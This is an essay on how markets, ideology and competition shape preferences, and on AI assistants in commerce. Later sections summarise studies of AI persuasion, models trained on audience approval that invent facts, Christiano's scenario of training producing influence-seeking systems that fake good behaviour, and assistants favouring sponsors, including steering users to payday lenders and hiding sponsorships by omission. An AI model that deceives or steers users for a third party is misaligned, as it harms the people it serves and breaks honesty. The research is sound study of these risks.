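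Friedrich Breyer and Joachim Weimann objected in 2015 that the design didn't support so broad a claim. One problem was that people in the market could trade over several rounds, whereas people choosing alone decided only once. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir tested this in a 2023 study. They reproduced the original gap, but found that moral behaviour also declined when people made the individual choice repeatedly, so they attributed the gap to repetition. In a larger project, 45 research teams each designed their own test of whether competition makes people behave less morally, with more than 18,000 participants in total. The average effect was negative but very small, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Markets themselves therefore probably don't do much immediate damage to people's morals, but none of these experiments followed participants for long enough to detect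 a lasting change.

### Ideology

The influences described so far mostly change what people want to buy or how they treat each other. Theorists of ideology study what people come to regard as fair, natural or possible. A worker who thinks she deserves her low wage won't demand a higher one, however badly she needs the money.

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote in *The German Ideology* (1845–46) that the class controlling material production also controls the production of ideas, so its ideas become the ruling ones. This class presents its own interest as everyone's. Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist who wrote his *Prison Notebooks* in a Fascist jail, wanted to explain why workers in rich countries had not revolted. He thought a ruling group governs by consent as well as force. He used the term hegemony for the way schools, churches and newspapers spread the group's view of the world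 until it becomes common sense and people judge their own situation by it.

In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), Herbert Marcuse applied the idea to consumption. He called needs false if particular social interests impose them on a person to repress her, and if satisfying them perpetuates toil, aggression and injustice. He thought most of the common desires to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest were false needs. A person may feel such a need intensely and be happy when she satisfies it, but Marcuse thought this happiness helps keep her from seeing what is wrong with society.

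The obvious objection is that Marcuse claims to know other people's needs better than they do. Hayek had already accused Galbraith of this kind of presumption, saying that the argument about created wants served to justify coercing people into spending their income on purposes Galbraith approved of. Marcuse saw the problem and wrote that individuals must ultimately decide for themselves which needs are true, but only "if and when they are free to give their own answer". The condition is reasonable, but it leaves the theorist to decide who is free, so he can always say that people who disagree with him aren't free yet.

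The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster raised a more technical objection to this tradition. Showing that a belief benefits the rulers doesn't explain why the ruled hold it. An explanation also needs a mechanism, such as a school curriculum, a censor, or the comfort of believing that the world is fair. Bowles similarly criticizes earlier writers on markets and culture for matching economic systems to values without saying how one produced the other.

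The division of Germany offers some evidence about how far a system can shape political views. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used a large household survey from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state or private forces should provide for groups such as the unemployed, the sick and the old. East Germans favoured the state more than West Germans did, even after allowing for income and other economic circumstances. The gap was larger for older people, who had lived under communism for longer. It was also shrinking, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would almost entirely disappear 20 to 40 years after reunification. They attributed about a third of the convergence to younger generations replacing older ones and the rest to individuals changing their minds.

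The comparison is imperfect because the two regions already differed in many ways before the Second World War. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed this in 2020, and also that about a fifth of the East's population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. People who disliked the system were presumably more likely to leave. The survey also can't separate the effects of propaganda from those of living with state nurseries and guaranteed jobs. Still, the age pattern and the convergence make it hard to believe that the system had no effect. If forty years of communism shaped East Germans' views, capitalism presumably shaped West Germans' views too, so neither group can serve as an unaffected baseline.

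### Persuasion by conversation

Hayek's defence of markets depended on the claim that no producer can determine what a consumer wants. Personalised advertising and AI systems give firms new ways to influence consumers, and whether the claim still holds is an empirical question.

Mobile Dev Memo's *The Prosperous Society*, a podcast series from July 2026, argues that Galbraith's picture fits today's advertising even less well. The series is a defence from within the advertising industry, which Mobile Dev Memo covers. In 1958, it argues, a few mass-market goods reached everyone through the same television advertisements, which might plausibly have created desires through repetition. Amazon now lists hundreds of millions of products, far more than anyone can browse. Advertising platforms use people's past behaviour to predict who will want what, so someone who already plays and pays for strategy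 games sees an advertisement for a new one. On this view, the advertisement mostly directs existing demand to a suitable product, though the series grants that persuasion still plays a part.

Targeted advertising helps small producers of unusual goods find customers they would otherwise struggle to reach. But platforms choose which advertisements to show based on the likelihood of a sale and the advertiser's bid, neither of which measures how well the product suits the buyer. They estimate that likelihood from people's past behaviour, which may itself reflect earlier advertising.

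*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the effect of persuasion from that of good matching. About 2,000 frequent readers each chose an e-book from a real catalogue. A fifth of the books were sponsored at random, so they suited readers no better than the rest. When an ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% with a chatbot told to persuade people. Adding a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning to the persuasive chatbot reduced the share only to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant drop.

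A persuasive chatbot can change a large share of people's choices, but Salvi and colleagues found no sign that it made people want books more. Participants could swap their book for one dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. This fits Hayek's view of advertising better than Galbraith's, but Hayek relied on rival sellers to offset each other's efforts, and they no longer address the buyer directly when one chatbot presents all the options.

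Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated a British policy, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and stood to win up to 1,000 pounds, moved opinions 8.3 percentage points more than a non-political chat did. AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the last experiment, people could give some of a one-pound bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

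The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. An unrestricted system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were roughly as persuasive as accurate ones. This matters for Stigler and Becker's argument because a message can change what people believe about a product without informing them about it.

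The effects faded, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on giving in a new decision. By Bowles's standard, a single conversation changed behaviour on the day much more than it changed preferences. People who use an AI assistant every day will have conversations with it over several years, and nobody yet knows whether the effects would add up.

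### When a system makes the preferences it satisfies

Suppose that people who grow up with cars rate life in a car-based town 8 out of 10 and in a rail-based town 5, and that people who grow up with railways give the opposite scores. Residents will later approve of whichever system their country builds, so their approval can't show that it built the right one. Galbraith worried about this circularity. If a system creates the preferences it satisfies, satisfying them cannot by itself justify the system. The same problem arises when an AI system shifts the preferences people use to score it, or when a government produces the consent it claims to rule by.

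The problem disappears if both groups prefer the rail-based town, because the comparison then holds whichever preferences count. It is also smaller for evidence about health or early death, which depends much less on how people have learned to feel. But the two groups often disagree, and then it would help to know which preferences deserve weight. Philosophers have proposed several tests, which give different answers in the following hypothetical case.

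Nora is in her sixties and sang in a choir until it closed. She then subscribed to a chatbot for company in the evenings. Its maker earns money as long as she subscribes, and has tuned its conversation to keep her talking. Two years later, a new choir opens nearby. Nora tries it once, goes back to the chatbot, and says she is glad to be someone who prefers a quiet evening at home.

Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), would ask whether Nora's preference has merely adapted to her options, like that of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. An adaptive preference shrinks to fit what is available through a process that the person doesn't notice or control, unlike a deliberate effort to want less. One sign of it is that the old preference returns when the option does. Nora's old preference didn't return when the choir did, which counts against calling her new one adaptive. But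 a habit or an addiction would also persist after the choir returned. The concept also fits advertising poorly, because advertising usually makes people want more than they have.

Frankfurt's account of second-order preferences suggests asking whether Nora endorses her preference for quiet evenings. She does, unlike his addict who hates his addiction. But she formed this view during the same two years of conversation with the chatbot. If the chatbot helped to form her preference, it may also have helped to form her approval of it, and asking whether she endorses that approval only repeats the problem. An endorsement test can identify people who are at odds with their own desires, but it can't detect influence that shaped both the desire and the endorsement.

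John Christman proposed in 1991 that whether a preference is a person's own depends on how it developed. Roughly, it is her own if she did not resist the process that formed it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it, and if nothing was impairing her ability to reflect on it. To apply this to Nora, someone would have to tell her how the company tuned the chatbot and see how she reacts. Salvi and colleagues did something like this on a small scale. After telling participants which books were sponsored, they again offered them a dollar in exchange for their book. Among people whom the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, from between 30% and 39%, so most of those who had kept it still did. But they were choosing between the book and a dollar, and might have preferred another book that the chatbot hadn't promoted.

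Christman's test gives a clear result if Nora is furious when she finds out what happened. If she doesn't mind, the result depends on whether her present or past self is judging, because the woman who sang in the choir might have resisted the process. Christman's condition about reflection is the most promising way to decide between them, because someone can investigate it without claiming, as Marcuse did, to know what she really needs. She could spend a month without the chatbot, go to the choir each week, and then say which she prefers. Her past would still influence her answer, but the company that sells the chatbot would have less influence on it.

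## How competition produces outcomes that few participants want

The people who run Nora's chatbot company might be happy for her to spend her evenings singing. But a rival that keeps users talking longer will hold on to more subscriptions, and a manager who ignores this may lose her job to someone who doesn't. Economists would call this a systemic incentive, a reward for certain behaviour that is built into a market or institution. It applies to whoever holds the role, so kinder managers won't change much if the reward stays the same.

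*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, introduced many AI researchers to this worry. Alexander imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, including this one. All the citizens hate the rules, but each obeys because she expects the others to enforce them. Alexander calls the force behind such outcomes Moloch, after the demon in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, but his point is that they can occur without anyone wanting them.

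If all the citizens stopped on the same day, they would be safe, and nobody would have a reason to start again. Many markets are harder to fix, because each firm gains by breaking an agreement to stop.

### Two firms and their customers

Suppose two firms sell similar products, and each can describe its product honestly or deceptively. Customers find out which only after paying, so they make no choices in this game. Each deception reduces their payoff by 4.

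| | Firm A | Firm B | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Only A deceives | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Only B deceives | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Both deceive | 2 | 2 | −2 |

If B is honest, A earns 5 by deceiving and 3 by being honest. If B deceives, A earns 2 by deceiving and 1 by being honest. Whatever B does, A earns more by deceiving, and the same is true for B. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and they end up with 2 each, though both would rather have 3. The customers do worst, since they would have been better off buying nothing.

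Some managers would refuse to lie even if honesty reduced their profits. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that the outcome would be different if they were 95% selfish. In this game, whether that is enough depends on how much harm the deception does. A firm that deceives customers while its rival stays honest gains 2, and its customers lose 4, so a manager will stay honest only if she gives their losses more than half the weight of her own profits. A weight of 5% would be enough only if customers lost more than 40. A little concern for customers can therefore prevent a firm from poisoning people for a small profit, but probably not from exaggerating what a vitamin pill does.

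A dilemma between firms can also be good for everyone else, so an outcome isn't bad just because competitors dislike it. If we replace "honest" with "high price" and "deceptive" with "low price", the firms' payoffs could be exactly the same, but now customers gain each time a firm cuts its price. Both firms would prefer to keep prices high, but competition gives each a reason to lower its own.

### Dilemmas, selection and stand-ins

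Alexander argues that the prisoner's dilemma, arms races, cancer and rat overpopulation share one principle: competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value, and those who refuse die out. But these examples involve different mechanisms, so a remedy for one may not work for another.

Participants in a dilemma can see what is happening and would sign a binding agreement to stop, but selection works even if nobody notices it. Alexander imagines rats on an island who have time to make art until food runs out. A few rats then give up art to look for food, and slightly more of their young survive. After enough generations no rat makes art, even if none of the remaining artists changed their minds. Similarly, if deceptive firms have a tenth of an industry's sales and grow by 20% a year while honest firms grow by 5%, the deceptive firms will have more than half the sales after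 17 years. An agreement among the existing firms won't help if a newcomer can enter the industry without signing it.

Selection can be very slow, however. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, a post on a history blog, makes this point about the classic case, in which population grows until people are barely surviving. After thousands of years, farmers were still bringing new land into cultivation when the industrial revolution changed how people produce things. World population never stalled in that time, so the outcome the theory predicts was too distant to matter much. This is less reassuring about software, because a company can copy a successful program in minutes.

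The remaining mechanism can operate without competitors. Suppose a team has ten hours a week and a sales target. An hour spent improving the product adds 1 to sales and 1 to buyers' satisfaction, while an hour spent rewriting the advertisement adds 2 to sales and nothing to satisfaction. A team that looks only at sales will spend all ten hours on the advertisement. Sales are a measurable stand-in for the satisfaction the firm was supposed to provide, and the harder the team pursues sales, the less satisfaction it produces. A monopoly or a government department can make the same mistake.

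The first half of *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes this mechanism. In his example, trial and error can find a message that persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly measure success at that. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these two tasks, since it makes trial and error much more powerful. Police could reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies could raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Even the companies' owners might not get what they want, because advisers would manipulate them into believing that their money was changing the world. People would notice some of these failures and fix the measures, but Christiano thinks this work would eventually become too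 complicated for humans and would itself rely on trial and error.

The second half of *What failure looks like* describes how training could select for AI systems that seek influence. Training searches through a huge number of possible behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own sake would score well, because performing well is a good way to get influence. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, which makes such systems more likely. But training changes systems gradually, so they might learn to do roughly the right thing before they were clever enough to fake it.

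Christiano describes a possible future without offering data, and he says that none of the concerns are new. His argument about measurement is more secure than his argument about influence, because it relies on something that already happens in ordinary institutions, while the argument about influence depends on what future training methods will produce.

### A product its users would pay to remove

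Consumers can also be caught in a collective trap, a product or practice that each person chooses because others do, though many would prefer that nobody had it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied whether TikTok and Instagram are such traps among more than 1,000 American college students.

They first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. A random draw then set the offer, and a student could receive it only if it was at least as high as the sum she had named. She had no reason to exaggerate, since naming a higher sum could lose her a deal she wanted but couldn't raise the payment. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same researchers, reports that the average user wanted 55 dollars to leave TikTok and 47 to leave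 Instagram.

Next, the researchers asked about deactivating the accounts of every participating student at the university. Students could ask to be paid for accepting this or offer to pay for it. According to the 2023 working-paper version, the researchers promised to carry out the deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. On average, TikTok users would have paid $24 for everyone to leave, and Instagram users $6. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform on campus.

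For the average user, using TikTok is worth 55 dollars more than being the only one to leave, but 24 dollars less than being on a campus where nobody uses it. Being the only one to leave is therefore 79 dollars worse than being on a campus without TikTok. For Instagram, the same difference is 53 dollars. Most of TikTok's apparent value comes from avoiding a loss that its popularity creates.

This weakens the inference that people benefit from what they use, even when they have perfect self-control and know exactly what they are buying. A student who opens TikTok every day shows that she prefers using it to being left out. Nobody offers her a campus where no one uses it, so her choices can't show whether she would prefer that. Her options depend on what other people choose, as well as on prices and her income.

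The researchers also asked how much students would need to be paid to leave each platform if everyone else taking part was being asked to leave too. The average fell, but only to 39 dollars for TikTok and 37 for Instagram. Many students would apparently want to go back even after some of their friends had left, so students who agreed to leave together might need a way to hold each other to the agreement.

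Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wished a platform didn't exist why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76% of these users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, to check that students weren't simply hostile to technology companies or to people staring at their phones. Students still placed a clearly positive value on maps, and only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without them. The map results don't rule out a more specific dislike, because a student might pay to get her classmates off TikTok just because she thinks it is bad for them.

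The exact sums deserve some caution. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, though 60% put a negative value on it in the experiment. Some may have wanted a month's break more than a permanent end. Students also thought there was only about a 45% chance that the collective Instagram deactivation would happen, though those who thought it more likely put an even more negative value on the platform. College students may fear missing out more than older people do. Some of the researchers have also founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

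Similar traps may exist elsewhere. In the 2023 version, 44% of people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex said they would prefer a world without any of those brands. Among iPhone owners, 91% wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. These surveys are weaker evidence than the main experiment because respondents had no money at stake.

A firm normally attracts people by making its product better. In a trap, where people join to avoid being left out, it can instead make life worse for those who stay away. Bursztyn and colleagues mention that TikTok hides comments from people without accounts and that X blocks them from seeing full threads. They don't think it is obvious that having more, smaller platforms would by itself solve the problem. Before stepping in, regulators would need to know how the benefits of extra users compare with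 the harms, and which products people would use instead.

### Language models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train AI systems to succeed in a market. They had two small, freely available language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the facts. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from short character descriptions, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

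The trained models usually beat their untrained versions. El and Zou used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for harmful content, which was more common after training in most cases. Their abstract gives large percentages for these increases, such as "188.6% more disinformation", but most of the starting rates were low. In the table below, a gain of 7.5 points means the trained model won 57.5% of comparisons instead of 50%.

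| Harmful content | Model and training | Before | After | Relative rise | Gain in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% | 5.9 points |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen, preferred versions only | 5.70% | 6.97% | 22.3% | 2.4 points |
| Populist language in campaign statements | Qwen, preferred versions only | 26.69% | 30.01% | 12.5% | 2.4 points |
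| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% | 4.79% | 188.6% | 7.5 points |

The abstract pairs some of these rises with gains from other models or training methods. For instance, it sets the 14% rise in deceptive marketing beside a 6.3% increase in sales, but the sales increase came from Llama trained only on preferred versions, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14% rise also amounts to only about three more pitches among 1,024 products. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and in two of those checks the trained and untrained models had identical rates.

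The increase in social media disinformation is more convincing. The number of posts containing it rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, and the increase was stable across all three checks. But Llama's rate on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though the trained model won more often. When El and Zou repeated the study with an audience described only by traits like age, sex and income, misrepresentation and populist language still rose by nearly a fifth on average, while disinformation in campaign statements didn't change.

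"Disinformation" here means only that GPT-4o found a number that wasn't in the source text. One post counted because it gave 80 deaths in a bombing where the news article reported at least 78. A lie without a number would not have counted.

Simulated audiences can show that training on approval may lead a model to invent things despite instructions not to, and they can help find more persuasive messages. When El and Zou showed real people pairs of product descriptions, people preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, which is close to the simulated result. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the number of comparisons suggests, because only 38 people made them. But those people bought nothing, and the simulated customers never received the product, so neither group could discover that a description was false. Real customers can return a watch case that turns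 out not to be silicone, and they can warn others.

No rival firms took part in El and Zou's experiment, although they call its result a race to the bottom. Each model's drafts competed with each other for approval, so the study is mainly evidence about what happens when developers optimise a measurable proxy such as approval. Whether companies would tolerate the resulting lies depends on what their customers, competitors and regulators do, which the study does not examine.

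### When competition corrects itself

Alexander asks why life isn't already much worse, given how many traps there are. Part of his answer is that firms still have to please people. A coffee plantation can't let quality fall too far, or nobody will buy the coffee. He thinks this protection is fragile, because it fails as soon as the plantation finds a pesticide that harms customers without their knowledge, and it would fail for workers if machines replaced them. People can also coordinate through laws, customs and professional rules, which have ended some harmful races. The two-firm game helps to show when they work.

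Concern for reputation can keep firms honest when they expect to meet again. Suppose each firm stays honest until the other deceives, and then deceives forever. A firm that deceives first gains 2 this year and loses 1 in every later year. Honesty is at least as profitable if a dollar next year is worth at least two-thirds of a dollar today, because the later losses are then worth at least 2 today. Those losses won't deter a firm that plans to close soon, or one whose deception would take years to come to light. Rival firms can keep prices high in the same way, so patience between competitors isn't always good for customers.

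Customers who can detect deception and leave can make deception unprofitable. A lone deceiver earns 2 more than it would by being honest, so it has a reason to stop once it expects to lose more than 2 in future sales. Reviews, refunds and independent testing all make such a loss more likely. But leaving is a poor remedy for a collective trap, where people stay because they would be worse off leaving alone.

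Regulators can change the payoffs by fining deception. An expected penalty of more than 2 makes honesty the better choice whatever the other firm does. If inspectors catch only one deception in ten, the fine has to be more than 20, and 20 is already four times what a lone deceiver earns.

When the United States began regulating medicine labels, the rules worked best where deception was easy to verify and no competitor could escape them. Around 1900, manufacturers sold remedies containing alcohol, opium or cocaine without saying so, and a maker who listed such ingredients risked losing customers to one who didn't. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 required labels to state how much of these substances a medicine contained. This rule covered every firm that sold across state lines, and a chemist could check a bottle against its label. The act worked much less well for claims about what a medicine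 could cure. In 1911 the Supreme Court decided that it didn't cover such claims. Congress banned false ones the next year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to defraud.

A rule that only one company follows may simply send users elsewhere. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on campaign statements, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, though it accepted sales pitches and social media posts. They could still train Qwen and Llama on campaign statements, because those models were free to download and nobody was checking.

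A rule can let people leave social media together when they can't arrange it alone. Australia has banned children under 16 from having accounts, and by early 2026, 34 American states and the District of Columbia prohibited or restricted phones in schools. A child misses less when her whole class is offline than when she leaves by herself. The case for a rule is weaker for adults, and Bursztyn and colleagues don't recommend a general ban, because many users in their experiment wanted the platforms to stay.

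## Whose side an AI assistant takes when it chooses for someone

Someone who asks an AI assistant to buy her something lets it make part of the decision, and other people with a stake in the outcome can then influence that decision without her noticing. By contrast, a student who can't get her classmates off TikTok still decides for herself whether to open it.

Suppose Priya types "get me to Mumbai on the 12th, not too expensive" into the assistant on a travel-booking site. The assistant first has to interpret her request, and its interpretation depends partly on how much she tells it. The developer who trained the underlying language model has also influenced what the assistant takes "not too expensive" to mean, and the booking site has added standing instructions, called a system prompt, which Priya can't see. The assistant then searches for flights. The site decides which airlines it can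 search, and the airlines decide what information to supply.

Next, the assistant ranks the options. An airline may have paid to advertise on the site, the site may earn more from some tickets than from others, and sellers may have written their descriptions to appeal to an AI system. If the price isn't fixed, as it might not be for a group booking or a hotel room, the assistant may negotiate with the seller's AI agent. Finally, it pays or asks Priya to approve the payment. She can still refuse, but she has seen only the options the assistant showed her.

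Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal, here Priya, relies on an agent that may serve other interests and has information she lacks. She could check its choice by searching every airline herself, but then she wouldn't need an assistant. The competing interests are usually the agent's own when the agent is a human travel agent, and those of the company that runs it when the agent is software.

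Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to buy an item for less than 500 dollars. The assistant finds it at 425 and at 450, and buys it at 450 because its company has a deal with that seller. Riedl and Desai distinguish this from a plain mistake, such as when a shopping bot paid 31.43 dollars, including fees, for a dozen eggs. A customer will probably notice the price of the eggs, but the user who got what she asked for may never learn that she paid 25 dollars too much. The company has no financial reason to correct the overpayment, since in Korinek and Balwit's terms the assistant is directly aligned with its operator.

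### How assistants earn money

OpenAI earns most of its revenue from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to use its models, but its advertising is growing quickly. It began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August the ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. This was about 2.5% of the company's total. In early December its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). She spoke just after Cyber Monday, when people shop unusually heavily, so the rate may not last.

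The advertisements appear on ChatGPT's free version and its cheaper Go plan, which most of its roughly 1 billion weekly users have, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue* cites an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that about 26% of responses carried one. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Touts Progress in 19-Week-Old Ad Business* (2026) reports that by June most of the spending was on advertisements that companies pay for by the click. OpenAI therefore earns more when people click an advertisement, whether or not they are happy with what they buy.

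Google also shows advertisements in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026), it chooses the advertisements using both the person's search and the generated answer. Anthropic has kept its assistant, Claude, free of advertisements.

An assistant's owner can also take a commission on sales, but OpenAI has had less success with selling inside the chat. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT, and shelved it six months later, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026).

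OpenAI says it labels its advertisements, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and doesn't let them influence those answers. But a company could instead tell its assistant to favour sponsors.

### A sponsored flight at twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 language models, acting as assistants on a flight-booking site, respond to a system prompt that asks them to prioritise a few sponsoring airlines. The request was worded as a suggestion, so that a model could decline. A traveller then asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and an unsponsored one at about half the price.

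Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Qwen3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The large differences between models given the same suggestion by the site show that both the site and the models' developers affect the result. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more, often in over 90% of trials.

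Going by clues such as a person's job, the models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to well-off travellers (64% of the time) than to poorer ones (49%). An agent working only for the traveller would recommend the cheaper flight to both, because the extra 700 dollars buys nothing, even if paying it hurts a rich traveller less. Letting the models reason before they answered made them significantly more likely to recommend the sponsored flight to well-off travellers, but had no clear overall effect for poorer ones.

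In a second experiment, the traveller asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a more expensive sponsored flight every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in more than 80% of trials. The models misled people mainly by leaving things out. When they mentioned the sponsored flight, they omitted the sponsorship 65% of the time and the price 21% of the time, on average. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight.

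The most worrying test involved payday loans, short-term, high-cost loans that often trap people in debt. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt instructed the model to promote certain payday lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". That condition gave the models a good reason not to mention the lenders. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in at most 1% of trials, while each of the nine other models did so in at least 60%.

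### Asking for a table

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o and on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten recommended it more often to travellers who seemed rich.

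Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% of the ticket price barely changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations. Raising the traveller's wealth from 500 to 200,000 dollars increased how often it recommended the sponsored option by about 80 percentage points. The model apparently followed the request to favour sponsors unless the traveller looked too poor to pay, without working out how much the site would earn.

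The exact rates depend on which model classifies the replies. The 46.9% figure is based on GPT-4o's classifications, but when Maier and colleagues had two other models classify the same replies, the averages were 65% and 71%. The classifiers disagreed even more about whether a reply had concealed a sponsorship, so Wu and colleagues' figures for concealment are less reliable than their figures for recommendations.

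Maier and colleagues then tested what travellers could do to counter this. In one test, the traveller's message included a sentence asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The open models' average rate of recommending the sponsored flight fell from 46.9% to 1.0%, and neither OpenAI model recommended it in 200 trials. The table may have contributed less than the paper's title suggests, because the same sentence also told the assistant to choose by price. When the traveller asked for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table, the average was 2.4%. Asking the assistant to act as an independent adviser was much less effective, with an average of 20.1%.

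This is an easy and useful trick when price is what matters and the assistant has the full list of flights. It won't help if the site leaves the cheapest flight off the list, or if the traveller can't say in advance what would make one option better than another.

Payday lenders appeared in 958 of 1,000 replies from the open models and in all 200 from the OpenAI models. Maier and colleagues counted these with a keyword search, which would also count replies that warned against such loans. They read 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the result by less than 2%. That sample is too small for such confidence, since even 30 correct classifications would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. The result would still be bad with an error that large. They didn't try the table on this task, and a comparison of payday lenders would be little help to someone who should avoid them all.

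Qwen3.6, one of the newest models in either study, came out in April 2026. Developers have since released many other models, which may behave better or worse.

### Loyal but easy to fool

An assistant with no instruction to favour anyone can still choose badly if sellers know its habits. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) reports that in tests of AI shopping agents, Claude Sonnet 4 picked products from the top half of the listings 77% of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed similar patterns. The paper also cites a study in which agents favoured the first offer they received so strongly that responding quickly gave sellers a 10 to 30 times greater advantage than offering better quality. People have such habits too, but these vary from person to person. If millions of shoppers use the same model, a trick that works on one assistant may work on all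 of them.

Affonso built a simulation to see how a platform and its sellers might exploit this. Six sellers offer products of different quality, and a simulated shopping agent chooses among them. The agent values quality and low prices but also gives extra weight to products that are near the top of the list, have badges or have cleverly written descriptions. The platform learns by trial and error how much to weigh quality against seller payments when ranking products. The sellers learn how much to pay and how aggressively to write their descriptions, without communicating with each other or the platform.

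Affonso measured consumers' benefit as the quality of the product they got minus its price. This benefit fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned. It rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned, because the better sellers had more money to spend on descriptions and the platform still ranked by quality. The two effects add up to a fall of 17.4%, but the benefit fell by 37.1% when both learned. The platform sold the top positions, and the sellers' descriptions worked best there. Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion, "vertical" because platforms and sellers are at different levels of the market rather than rivals. It would be hard to prosecute under laws against collusion, which usually require evidence that firms coordinated.

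No language model took part in the test that produced the 37.1% figure, and the result depends heavily on how strongly Affonso assumed the agent prefers the top of the list, so it is not an estimate of what happens in real shops. A more useful finding, from a separate test, is that sellers' tricks harmed consumers only when the platform ranked entirely by payment. Requiring platforms to give quality some weight in the ranking might therefore stop sellers from making things worse, though the platform could still do harm by itself.

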